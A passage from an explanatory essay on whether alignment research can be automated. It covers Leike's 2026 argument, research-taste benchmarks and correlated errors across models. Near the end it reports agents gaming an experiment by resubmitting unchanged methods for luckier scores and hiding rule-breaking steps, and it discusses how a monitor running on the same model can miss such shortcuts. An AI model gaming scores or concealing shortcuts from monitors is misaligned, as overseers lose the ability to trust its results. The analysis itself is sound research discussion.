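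This result is consistent with the poor scores on TASTE because the agents didn't have to recognize a good idea in advance. They could try one and see its score half an hour later. Research of this kind can succeed with mediocre taste, provided that experiments take little time and compute and the score measures the right thing.

### Leike's 2026 reassessment

Leike had made a similar argument in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, several months before these studies. He guessed that the fuzzy tasks for which his team at Anthropic had labels might not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add and it had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. TASTE partly fits this guess. Of five models that Baig and colleagues tested at several levels of effort, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test. Its score in the standard version rose from 48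 to 60 percent.

Leike thinks the lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks doesn't rule out automating alignment research, which is itself one of them, because researchers have already made progress measurable in several areas. Automated audits measure how well aligned a company's models are, and automated attacks test the safeguards meant to contain a misbehaving model. Researchers studying how to supervise models stronger than their supervisors can measure how much of its ability a strong model keeps when trained on weak supervision. In other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, training against it, and revising it until it becomes hard to exploit.

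He also expects to manage without good taste where nobody can measure it. Models could try many ideas, including ones an expert would have dismissed, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times. Decisions that require taste took up only a very small part of his team's time, so automating everything else would still speed up the work considerably. He expects researchers to be able to understand the work of a system that does alignment research about as well as they do, because the work would be in their own field.

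The success of Chen and colleagues' agents supports the part of this argument about measurable research. The point about time is weaker, because choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and determine whether the next six months of work are worth anything. This is why Baig and colleagues tested the judging of proposals.

A reader who commented under the essay raised a different problem. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, their errors of judgment would be correlated, and no independent group would catch them. These errors would also be spread throughout the work, because an agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgments about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. People would therefore have no separate "taste"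 step to check. The reader also expected the errors to become more common as models surpass human abilities, because there would be fewer human examples to guide their judgment.

Correlated errors would undermine Leike's proposal to replicate findings. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.8 percent of the time, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot would all miss it 20 percent of the time. Using models from different companies only partly helps. In Davidson and colleagues' tests on share prices, GPT and Gemini models were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

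Chen and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, because the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others concealed a step that broke the rules. Such a monitor is least likely to detect a shortcut that the model classifies as legitimate. The unseen benchmark was a stronger safeguard because it did not depend on the monitor detecting the shortcut. But people had chosen that benchmark too, and if all the tests for deception missed the same kind of deception, every agent could miss it and still score highly.
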